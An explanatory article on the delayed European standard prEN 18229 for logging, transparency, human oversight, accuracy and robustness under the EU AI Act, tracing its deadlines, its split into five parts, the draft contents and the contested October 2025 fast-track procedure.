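# The delayed European standard on AI logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229)

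## What the Commission ordered and why the standard matters

prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", is a draft European standard on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness in artificial intelligence systems. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and a published European standard carries the prefix "EN". Two standards bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrotechnical matters), are writing it in several parts, on an order that the European Commission placed in 2023. The standard should give companies a technical route to complying with four articles of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC had a legal deadline in 2025 and missed it. When the EU's legislators amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties in question, they named the late standards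 as one cause of a heavier compliance burden, in recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### Four articles and the word "appropriate"

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems. These are systems used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, or in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

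Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 13 requires it to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and to come with instructions that explain its capabilities, limits and risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness (resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies) and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

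The word "appropriate" makes the accuracy requirement hard for providers to apply. A company that sells software for finding cancer in scans, for example, must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare the level and the metric in its instructions, according to the European Commission's official text of *Article 15*. The article sets no number and doesn't choose a metric. If 10 patients in 1,000 have cancer, software that always reports "no cancer" is 99% accurate in the statistical sense but misses every sick patient. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, used cancer diagnosis to make this point and welcomed the Commission's response. The order defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task, and treats statistical accuracy as one possible measure of it. This definition is better, but it still gives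 the company no threshold.

Robustness has the same problem. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect such legal terms with what machine-learning researchers can measure.

A standard will probably not supply the missing numbers either. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) point out in *Standard Setting* that food safety experts can set a maximum lead content and a laboratory can test for it. They think AI experts are unlikely to manage anything similar, because AI systems are too diverse and the field has no decades of experience to draw on. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, took much the same view in its 2024 paper *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It expected standards to set out how a provider chooses an accuracy metric and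 threshold and shows that they suit the system. For logging, it suggested a minimum set of data (timestamps, versions, user actions) and rules for drawing up and testing a logging plan. For human oversight, it wanted criteria for testing whether the chosen measures work, with real people taking part where necessary. Providers can therefore hope for a procedure that an outsider can check.

### What a provider gains by following a standard

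Since 1985, the EU has set "essential requirements" for products in law and left the technical detail to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support an EU law.

Following a standard is voluntary. If a provider follows one, authorities and courts presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on AI standards, describes it as a shift in the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not conform.

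The presumption has two limits, both in the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. It applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and only to the extent that the standard covers the law's requirements. If a standard dealt with half of Article 14, a provider would still have to prove its compliance with the other half. Every harmonised standard therefore has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the provisions of the law and lists what it leaves out. The Joint Research Centre also notes that a document containing only recommendations cannot support the presumption.

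Without a cited standard, a provider has to work from the legal text. It can also use handbooks, industry guides or legal opinions, which Pouget and colleagues observe may arrive sooner or fit a particular product better. But none of these has official standing, so the provider must persuade an authority that its product meets the legal requirements. The lack of a standard can also prevent providers of biometric systems from assessing their own products. Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 allows them to do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission may adopt itself. Otherwise they must bring in an outside assessment body.

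### The order and its amendment

The Commission adopted its order on 22 May 2023 as Implementing Decision C(2023)3215. Standards catalogues such as iTeh's list it as *M/593*. CEN and CENELEC could have refused the order, but they accepted it.

The order covers ten subjects: risk management, governance and quality of datasets, record-keeping through logging, transparency and information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment. According to a call for experts on StandICT.eu, a platform that supports European standards work, the committee assigned record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness to the AI trustworthiness framework. It assigned cybersecurity to a separate standard, although Article 15 covers it together with accuracy and robustness.

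In May 2023 the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) had therefore allowed for an amendment once the law was final. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission issued the new version of the order on 23 June 2025 as *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871. It legally replaces the 2023 decision, which the Commission repealed because so much of the text had changed. iTeh's *M/613* and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) still call it an amendment.

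The 2025 order kept the ten subjects from 2023 but changed what CEN and CENELEC had to deliver on each. They must now produce harmonised standards in support of a law, rather than "European standards" in support of a policy. On logging, transparency, human oversight and robustness, the standards must cover every element of the corresponding provision of the Act (Articles 12, 13, 14 and 15(4)). On accuracy, they must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their metrics. Where a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

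CEN and CENELEC often save time by adopting international standards from ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies. Under the 2025 decision, they may do so for the AI Act only where the international text is compatible with the law's purpose and definitions. The Commission had already tested ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, against the Act's article on quality management and rejected it because its concept of risk was too different. According to the Joint Research Centre, existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act aims to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. The drafters therefore had less ready-made text to draw on than they would in many other fields.

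### Which document set which deadline

Press reports have said the standards were originally due in August or autumn 2025, but the legal texts indicate an earlier date.

| Document | Standards due | Request expires |
|---|---|---|
| Draft request, 5 December 2022 | 31 January 2025 | 30 November 2025 |
| Request M/593, 22 May 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 28 February 2026 |
| Draft amendment, 14 January 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 |
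| Amended request M/613, 23 June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 |

The original binding deadline was 30 April 2025. Pouget and colleagues give that date for the 2023 request, and the drafting committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) also have April 2025. The date also fits the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which moves the due date of the final report from 30 April 2025 to the amended deadline of 31 August 2025. None of these texts lists autumn 2025 as a delivery date. The closest match is the expiry date in the 2022 draft, which never took effect.

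The same committee slides, from September 2025, give the new deadline as August 2026, but the decision itself, which is legally binding, sets it at 31 August 2025. August 2026 was when the high-risk duties were then due to begin, so the date on the slide may be a mistake.

The amended deadline was never realistic. CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. In January 2025 the Commission proposed an extension to the end of August, but it adopted the extension only on 23 June, less than ten weeks before the new deadline. The decision gave the two bodies two months just to submit an updated work programme. Missing the deadline carried no automatic penalty, and the order remains valid until February 2027.

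### From working draft to Official Journal

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC created it in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its experts come from more than 20 countries and join through their national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. The committee's Working Group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", is responsible for prEN 18229.

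Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee. In its reply, the European Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the sample may not be representative. The Commission has no official figures on the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

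A standard normally passes through seven stages.

The working group's experts write the working draft and circulate it for comment. An editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone unhappy with an answer can ask for reconsideration. The group decides by consensus, in private.

The group then sends its draft to the Commission for review. In other fields, outside consultants often do this review, known as the HAS ("harmonised standards") assessment. For the AI Act, Commission staff do it themselves, using the consultants' checklist. They check, for instance, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They cannot rewrite the technical content, but they have influence because the Commission later decides whether to cite the standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts this way and found problems with the standards'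 level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together.

At the enquiry stage, the national standards bodies open the draft to public comment and vote on it. Approval depends on both the number of members in favour and the population they represent. ETUC reported that prEN 18286, the sister standard on quality management, failed on both measures in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. The working group then has to settle the comments, including those that contradict each other. It can reject a country's request and risk losing that country's vote. It can also drop a disputed passage, which Pouget and colleagues warn may leave part of the Commission's order unfulfilled. Providers would then get no presumption of conformity on that point.

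In the **formal vote**, the national bodies accept or reject the revised text. A body that votes yes should propose only minor edits. A rejection can send the draft back for more drafting and a new vote.

CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale. A company can use it from that day, but the presumption of conformity does not yet apply.

Commission staff assess whether the published text satisfies the order and matches the AI Act. The Commission alone decides, and it can refuse.

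If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts an implementing act and cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. In the Commission's view, the standard becomes part of EU law only then. This affects public access, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission holds that the ruling does not extend to drafts. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard falls short of the law, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

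## What the drafts cover and how one standard became five

CEN and CENELEC set out to write a single standard on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but are now preparing five under the number 18229, one for each subject. Each part will need its own citation in the Official Journal, so a provider could have a presumption of conformity for its logs and still have to show by other means that its system meets the accuracy requirements.

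### From one document to five

According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 decided early on to write its own trustworthiness and risk management standards, rather than develop them jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". Its Working Group 4 sent a working draft to national experts on 12 November 2024 and gave them until 10 December to comment. StandICT.eu's call for comments, *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), describes the content as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general requirements for AI systems in any sector.

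In September 2025 ETUC reported that the group had split the standard in two because work on logging, transparency and human oversight was further along than work on accuracy and robustness. Part 1 covered the first three subjects and Part 2 covered the other two. ETUC was still using this numbering in February 2026.

More splits followed within months. On 11 March 2026 the Serbian standards body approved a project for a new Part 3 on "transparency and human oversight" (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). By the end of May, Part 1 covered only logging. A July data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists three separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight. The German standards body opened projects for accuracy and robustness on 4 August, listed separately as Part 4 (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*) and Part 5 (also from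 DIN).

| Part | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Work item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | JT021008 |
| 2 | Transparency | 13 | no number in the public listing |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | JT021056 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | JT021058 |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | JT021059 |

A work item is the committee's project number. Part 1 has the same number as the original framework, JT021008, which DIN has listed since March 2024. In an older document, that number therefore refers to all five subjects.

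The national catalogues record the 2026 splits but not the reason for them. The reason from 2025 may still apply, since a dispute about robustness tests can no longer delay the text on logging. But national bodies and Commission officials now have five drafts to process.

"Part 2" means accuracy and robustness in sources from 2025 and early 2026, but it now means transparency. Catalogues can also mislead, because their editors do not always update an entry's title and description together. One DIN entry has the new title "Part 1: Logging" above a description of the old general framework. The page headers of the Part 1 draft misprint its number, 18229-1, as 18226-1.

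### A narrower scope

The drafters also dropped part of their original plan. A Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), still gives the earlier scope, which covered terminology, concepts, high-level requirements, guidance and "a method to contextualize those to specific stakeholders, domains or applications". With such a method, makers of medical software and recruitment software could each have worked out what the same general requirement meant for them.

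In November 2025 ETUC reported that new scopes for the two parts had been approved. Neither scope includes the method any longer. Each part now provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on its named subjects and "is not specific to any particular sector". The five current parts keep this formula where a scope is public, as in the StandICT.eu listings for transparency (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and accuracy.

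ETUC gives no reason for the change, but it fits the Commission's order, which asks for requirements that an outsider can verify. Those would have been hard to write into a general framework. The change also leaves a gap, and unless another standard fills it, each provider will have to work out how the general requirements apply in its own field and defend its interpretation.

### Logging: Part 1

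CEN and CENELEC sell the drafts. A free sample of Part 1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains the definitions and the first requirements, and ends in the first row of a table in clause 5.2. Only the headings are public from clause 5.3 onwards.

The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. The examples in the sample include a new sensor reading, a drop in prediction accuracy, a change in security status and a decline in data quality. A note adds that an expected change that fails to happen is also an event. If a nightly system check is due at 2 a.m. and doesn't run, the provider may need to record that.

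The drafters took the purposes of logging from Article 12. The logs should help identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They should also support the provider's monitoring of the product after sale and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Additional requirements apply to systems for remote biometric identification, which recognise people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database.

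The sample's definition of traceability partly specifies how much detail logs need. They must let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor can test this by trying to reconstruct a given day from the logs.

The provider must also choose a level of traceability, using a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. The only question in the free sample is whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it, so at least in this case it cannot choose a retention period purely for convenience.

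The remaining headings in Part 1 show that clause 5.3 deals with choosing the events to log and with "continual reassessment" of that choice. Reassessment matters because, according to a note in the definitions, the provider will not necessarily have identified every risk before the system goes on sale. A list of events drawn up at launch could therefore miss a problem that later causes harm. Clause 5.4 covers storage, retention, protection of the logs and privacy.

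Clause 5.5 groups the events by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, detecting possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and helping the deployer. For remote biometric identification, clause 5.6 has separate headings for the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review the results. The draft ends with requirements for the technical documentation and the instructions for use, followed by Annex Z.

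### An illustration: screening job applications

The example is a hypothetical provider whose software reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends everyone above 70 for an interview. The groups in the left column come from the draft's headings. The events are invented, and the full text may require other events.

| Group of events in Part 1 | What this provider might consider logging |
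|---|---|
| Hazardous situations | The software finds no work history in a CV but scores it anyway. A rejection goes out although no recruiter has opened the file. |
| Substantial modification | The employer starts using the scores to decide on promotions. A technician installs a model that was not among the planned updates. |
| Post-market monitoring | The share of women among recommended applicants falls from 45% to 30% in a month. |
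| Help for the deployer | A CV arrives in a language that the software does not support. A recruiter overrules a score. |

A rejected applicant counts as a possible victim because the draft's definition of harm covers interference with fundamental rights, including economic interference, whether or not the person is aware of it. The missing review by a recruiter is an event in the sense described above because it was an expected step that did not take place.

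The first entry under "substantial modification" is fairly clear, because it changes the intended purpose. The second is harder, because a retrained model may or may not meet the definition. A change counts only if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The log entry can alert the provider to a possible substantial modification, but someone still has to decide whether the change is one.

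It is also hard to decide how long to keep logs. Suppose the software misreads a popular CV template and nobody discovers this for 18 months. If the provider considers a lost job opportunity irreversible harm, it would need logs that go back at least that far. But these logs concern identifiable people, and keeping them longer increases the privacy risk. The provider could store a version number, a score and an error code instead of the CV, but it might then be unable to show why the software failed.

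The section on biometric identification would not apply to this product, which identifies nobody at a distance.

### The standards that Part 1 depends on

A provider cannot follow the draft of Part 1 without also using its three normative references, which are documents whose content partly or wholly counts as requirements of Part 1.

In the first step of the procedure, the provider evaluates hazardous situations it has already identified. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers how to identify them and also supplies the definitions of harm, hazard and hazardous situation. The definition of traceability comes from EN 18286, on quality management.

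Much of the technical detail on logging appears to be in the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. The free sample of its 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has headings for three groups of triggers for logging. The first group arises in operation and includes software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. The second comes from automated monitoring, which may detect bias, an attack or "model drift" (a gradual change in how well a model fits its data). The third comes from human oversight. Other headings separate required from recommended information and cover third-party access to logs.

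According to the introduction to that draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and logging adds complexity and can slow the system down. The first point supports the continual reassessment in Part 1, and the second is a reason not to record everything.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the relationship as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one places it in the legal framework and adds Annex Z. JTC 21 thus kept control of the legal text, as it had wanted in 2024, without having to write a logging specification from scratch.

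The arrangement saves work but makes Part 1 depend on other projects. In July 2026 Portail Qualité listed EN 18286 as published, while prEN 18228 and ISO/IEC 24970 were still under development. If the drafters of prEN 18228 change what counts as a hazardous situation, they also change what a provider has to log under Part 1. Different working groups are responsible for these texts. In December 2025 ETUC described a forum within JTC 21 that looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms, partly by following specific examples from one draft to the next.

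### Human oversight: Part 3

DIN has published a one-paragraph scope for Part 3 and, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a detailed contents list. The headings show which topics the drafters chose and how they arranged them, but not how strict the requirements are.

A provider will apparently have to start by identifying risk scenarios, then consider how quickly a person would need to react, and then select and document oversight measures. One heading in the list covers cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time. Another covers "overload and conflict", which presumably means supervisors who face too many alerts or contradictory duties.

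The three categories of measures are retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The time available to act seems important in choosing between them. In the recruitment example, a recruiter can check a recommendation before anyone sends a rejection, so constant supervision would add little. A machine that could injure a worker within a second leaves no time for review, and perhaps not enough for someone to respond to an alert.

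Some measures will be left to the deployer. The draft has headings on the conditions for this and on "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after other measures. These headings suggest that a provider cannot just sell a dangerous system and tell the customer to watch it carefully. The text under them is not public, so it is unclear how firm that limit is.

The draft also has a clause on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, with one heading on awareness and another on testing. Even with a warning in the manual, a recruiter who has accepted 200 recommendations in a row may accept the next one without reading it. Testers could detect this, for instance by inserting wrong recommendations and counting how many of them the recruiters catch. The Joint Research Centre had asked for evidence of this general kind, though the contents list does not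 specify a method.

The person in charge must also be able to disregard an output, override it, reverse it or bring the system to a safe state. Separating these functions is sensible because they can require quite different engineering. Ignoring a score requires nothing from the software, but reversing a decision that has already reached an applicant requires a record of the decision and a way to undo its effects.

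Biometric identification again has its own clause. Its headings cover a technical block on unreviewed identifications, the review process, and the reviewers' independence and competence. Part 1 complements this clause with a heading on logging the people involved in the review.

### Accuracy, robustness and the problem of context

Accuracy and robustness were the less advanced subjects in 2025 and are now the last two parts. Both are difficult. For robustness, *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single definition could fill the gaps in Article 15. A provider must first decide which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances the system should withstand.

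On the first question, they compare two kinds of video software. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that uses software to detect theft may accept false alarms so long as the software misses few real thefts. A test of whether performance "stays stable" therefore has to measure different things in the two cases.

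For the second question, they compared two medical studies. Both used convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition model, to detect disease, and measured how well the model separated positive from negative cases before and after a disturbance.

In one study, researchers subjected a model for kidney cancer tissue images to six kinds of adversarial attack, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause an error, at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tested it on American X-rays. The danger there was a difference between populations. A good result on either test would be little evidence that a model is safe from the other danger. Two chosen examples cannot show how often the right test varies between products, but they do show that it would be a mistake for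 a standard to prescribe one robustness test for all medical imaging.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will solve this. The existing ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only neural networks and is general. They also see a contradiction in the Joint Research Centre's wish for a few requirements that apply across sectors yet are precise enough to guide a particular provider. They point out that the Commission ordered at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them, where a standard cannot cover every use.

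They propose layered standards. General standards would define principles and terms. Domain-specific standards would list the likely disturbances, their causes and suitable countermeasures. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests, benchmarks and experience, and providers could add new methods to it between official updates.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy would be slow, because a committee that could not finish its general standards on time would have to write, or at least coordinate, many more. The repository would be quicker to update, but its new entries would only be informative, so a provider could not rely on them for a presumption of conformity.

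A more modest solution might fit within Part 5. The standard could require every provider to name the performance measure that matters, list the disturbances it expects, justify the loss of performance it will tolerate, and publish its test results in the technical documentation. Providers would still choose their own tests, but they would have to give reasons that an assessor could challenge. The old framework's method for adapting requirements to particular applications might have served a similar purpose. DIN's entry for Part 5 contains only a title and project details, so it is unknown whether the draft includes anything similar.

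## How the delivery dates slipped from 2025 onwards

By early December 2026, nineteen months after the original legal deadline, CEN and CENELEC had published none of the five parts. They had opened two, on logging and human oversight, to public comment. The only publication date in the public listings is a forecast of 30 May 2027 for the logging part.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In February 2025, three months after the working draft had gone to national experts, JTC 21 gave the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, including the trustworthiness framework. The Commission returned preliminary assessments of five, including the framework. In April, ETUC reported that the group was still working through comments on its draft. ETUC warned of delays but still expected the AI drafts to go out for public consultation one after another over the summer.

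That same month CEN-CENELEC admitted the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025). No draft went out that summer. In September the committee's secretariat told national officials, in slides for the Council of the EU, to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for the key AI Act standards.

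In November 2025 the chair of JTC 21, Hallensleben (2025), expected most enquiries to start between then and February 2026, and the working groups to settle most of the comments in the second quarter. He put a question mark on his slide after August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to begin. A month later ETUC published two dates for prEN 18229 itself, which then had two parts, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

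| Forecast made in | What was expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI drafts go to enquiry over the summer | The first, on quality management, went out on 30 October 2025 |
| April 2025 | Work finishes in 2026 | No part of 18229 published by early December 2026 |
| September 2025 | First standards in Q3 or Q4 2026 | EN 18286, on quality management, came out in July 2026 |
| October 2025 | Key standards available by Q4 2026 | Logging now forecast for 30 May 2027 |
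| December 2025 | Enquiry on logging, transparency and human oversight on 23 January 2026 | Logging: 28 May 2026. Human oversight: about 30 July 2026. Transparency: no date in the public listings |
| December 2025 | Enquiry on accuracy and robustness on 11 February 2026 | The German standards body opened its projects for both on 4 August 2026 |

Even the short-range forecasts were wrong. In December 2025, the enquiry on logging was expected to open in about six weeks, but it opened more than five months later.

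CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 still lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for the start of the enquiry, so the draft was more than fifteen months late. By the same measure, the quality management draft was only seven weeks late, according to CEN's *prEN 18286*, and the cybersecurity draft a little over eight months late, according to CEN's *prEN 18282*. The comparison is slightly unfair because Part 1 inherited the project number of the original framework, so the 2025 date was probably meant for a document on all five subjects.

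### The position in December 2026

| Part | Enquiry | Result | Publication forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging | Opened 28 May 2026 | Not in the public listings | 30 May 2027 |
| 2. Transparency | No date in the public listings | – | None |
| 3. Human oversight | Opened about 30 July 2026 | Not in the public listings | None |
| 4. Accuracy | No date in the public listings | – | None |
| 5. Robustness | No date in the public listings | – | None |

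The enquiry on logging closed around 20 August if it lasted twelve weeks, like the one on quality management. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 30 July as the date of the British draft on human oversight. The German draft followed on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October, according to the German entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft. National bodies set their own consultation periods, so companies in other countries may have had less time to comment.

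The status of the other three parts is less clear. In July, Portail Qualité listed transparency as under development and did not list accuracy or robustness, but its list was selective. An enquiry on any of the three may have opened since.

CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the expected date for several AI Act standards, without linking it to a particular part of prEN 18229. That date is close to the catalogue's date for logging, but it would be optimistic for accuracy and robustness if their enquiries have not started.

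Few details of the delays are public, partly because JTC 21 does not publish its agendas or minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint covers this point, and in April 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for a meeting with Commission staff about it (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to act (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, providers planning around these standards have to work out the schedule from shop listings and a trade union newsletter.

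### The October 2025 package

The technical boards met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an exceptional package of measures, which changed the normal procedure at two points.

Before the enquiry, a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts in place of the working groups. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments".

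If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote. The committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts. The trustworthiness framework was a plausible candidate because it was so late, and in December ETUC wrote that work on both of its parts was "significantly speeding up". But the working group still followed its usual steps that winter. According to ETUC, the editor circulated answers to the comments in December, and experts could ask for reconsideration until 4 January on logging, transparency and human oversight, and until 27 January on accuracy and robustness. The group reviewed the requests in two meetings for each part. So even if prEN 18229 was among the six, its experts could still contest the text, but the schedule was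 tight. One window ran over Christmas, and for the other part, the first review meeting took place the day after the deadline.

The leaders of several AI standards projects objected within days. In a letter that MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) summarised on 23 October, they asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, arguing that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Committee members also warned of "serious unintended consequences", according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

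CEN-CENELEC replied the same day that the step was exceptional and meant to ensure timely delivery (MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025)). Its longer statement added that the drafting group would only help consolidate the texts, that every draft would still go through a public enquiry, and that the boards had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Hallensleben's slides of 19 November, which were not a reply to the letter, mention "more time for consensus building" among the circumstances of the work. The Commission sided with the boards at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that month.

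The objectors have a point about the internal rules. According to CEN-CENELEC's summary of those rules, attached to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, a European standard goes through a public enquiry, "followed by a Formal Vote" and final ratification. Skipping the vote departs from that sequence, though it is unclear from the summary whether the boards may make exceptions.

Dropping the vote seems more worrying than using a small drafting group, because the working group and then the national bodies still see the group's text and can reject it. If a draft passes its enquiry but attracts 800 comments, 50 of which point out real errors, the committee normally corrects the errors and the national bodies vote on the corrected text. Under the package, the errors go into the published standard, and if the Commission cites it, providers build their products around requirements that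 the committee already plans to change.

The change also gives national bodies a reason to vote no on a draft they broadly support but want corrected. Previously, they could vote yes and rely on the committee to make the corrections before the final vote. Now a yes vote may lead to immediate publication without the corrections.

### The quality management standard as a test

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard whose progress from enquiry to citation is publicly documented. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the boards had adopted the package, and closed on 22 January 2026. The draft fell short on both voting criteria, members in favour and population. ETUC did not publish the required percentages, the vote shares or the names of the countries that voted against, so it is impossible to tell how far the draft fell short. It is also unclear whether any country voted against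 it because of the package.

The project editor proposed an answer to each of the 1,288 comments, and the working group met in London from 2 to 6 March to consider requests for reconsideration. Because the enquiry had failed, CEN and CENELEC could not use the shortcut and held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry. The revised text passed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms the approval in June, and its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July.

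The standard's scope changed after the enquiry draft, which covered the "improvement" of a quality management system and was addressed to organisations that provide AI systems in general. The later version omits improvement and is addressed primarily to organisations that supply high-risk systems. The details of the comments are not public, so nobody outside the process can say how much of the rest changed.

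According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. This was eleven and a half months after the enquiry opened, including the time taken by a failed vote. When the enquiry opened, the catalogue forecast publication for 31 January 2027, so the standard came out six months early. The forecast of 30 May 2027 for logging could also be too pessimistic.

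At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would publish the logging standard around the end of February 2027, and the Commission would cite it in mid-May. The human oversight standard would follow about two months later. Both would be available before December 2027, when the first postponed high-risk duties begin.

prEN 18229 will probably take longer than EN 18286. Quality management is a familiar subject with established standards, and the draft of EN 18286 has annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Nothing comparable exists for the accuracy and robustness of every kind of AI system. The draft of EN 18286 also had no normative references, so a company could apply it alone. Part 1 of prEN 18229 has three, and two of those documents were still unfinished in July 2026. JTC 21 also had more work by then. It had one AI Act draft in enquiry in late 2025 but several to deal with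 in the summer of 2026, and many of the same experts and officials presumably have to read the comments.

If prEN 18229 passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and save several months. Providers would get the standard sooner, but if it passed only narrowly, it might be published without the kind of thorough revision that EN 18286 went through because it failed its enquiry.

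### Why the work took so long

The Commission originally allowed just over 23 months for the work, from May 2023 to April 2025. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut this to four. If Part 1 comes out in May 2027, it will have taken four years from the original order. The six-year average covers every field and may be counted from a different starting point, but it suggests that prEN 18229 is late mainly because its deadline was too short for most standards to meet.

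The drafters also lost time because their task kept changing. For the first fourteen months of the order, they were writing a standard for a law not yet in force. The amended order arrived in June 2025, and the committee did not approve new scopes for the two parts until that autumn. In March 2026, when the enquiry should already have been under way, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) still had transparency and human oversight together in one part. Other projects had the same problem. The risk management group, for example, finished its draft in December 2025 while its revised scope was still awaiting approval. The dated documents support late agreement on scope more clearly than any other explanation for the delay.

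In Copenhagen, the Commission's representatives instead attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. This seems odd, since around 200 participants from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes the committee as the largest and most inclusive anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries.

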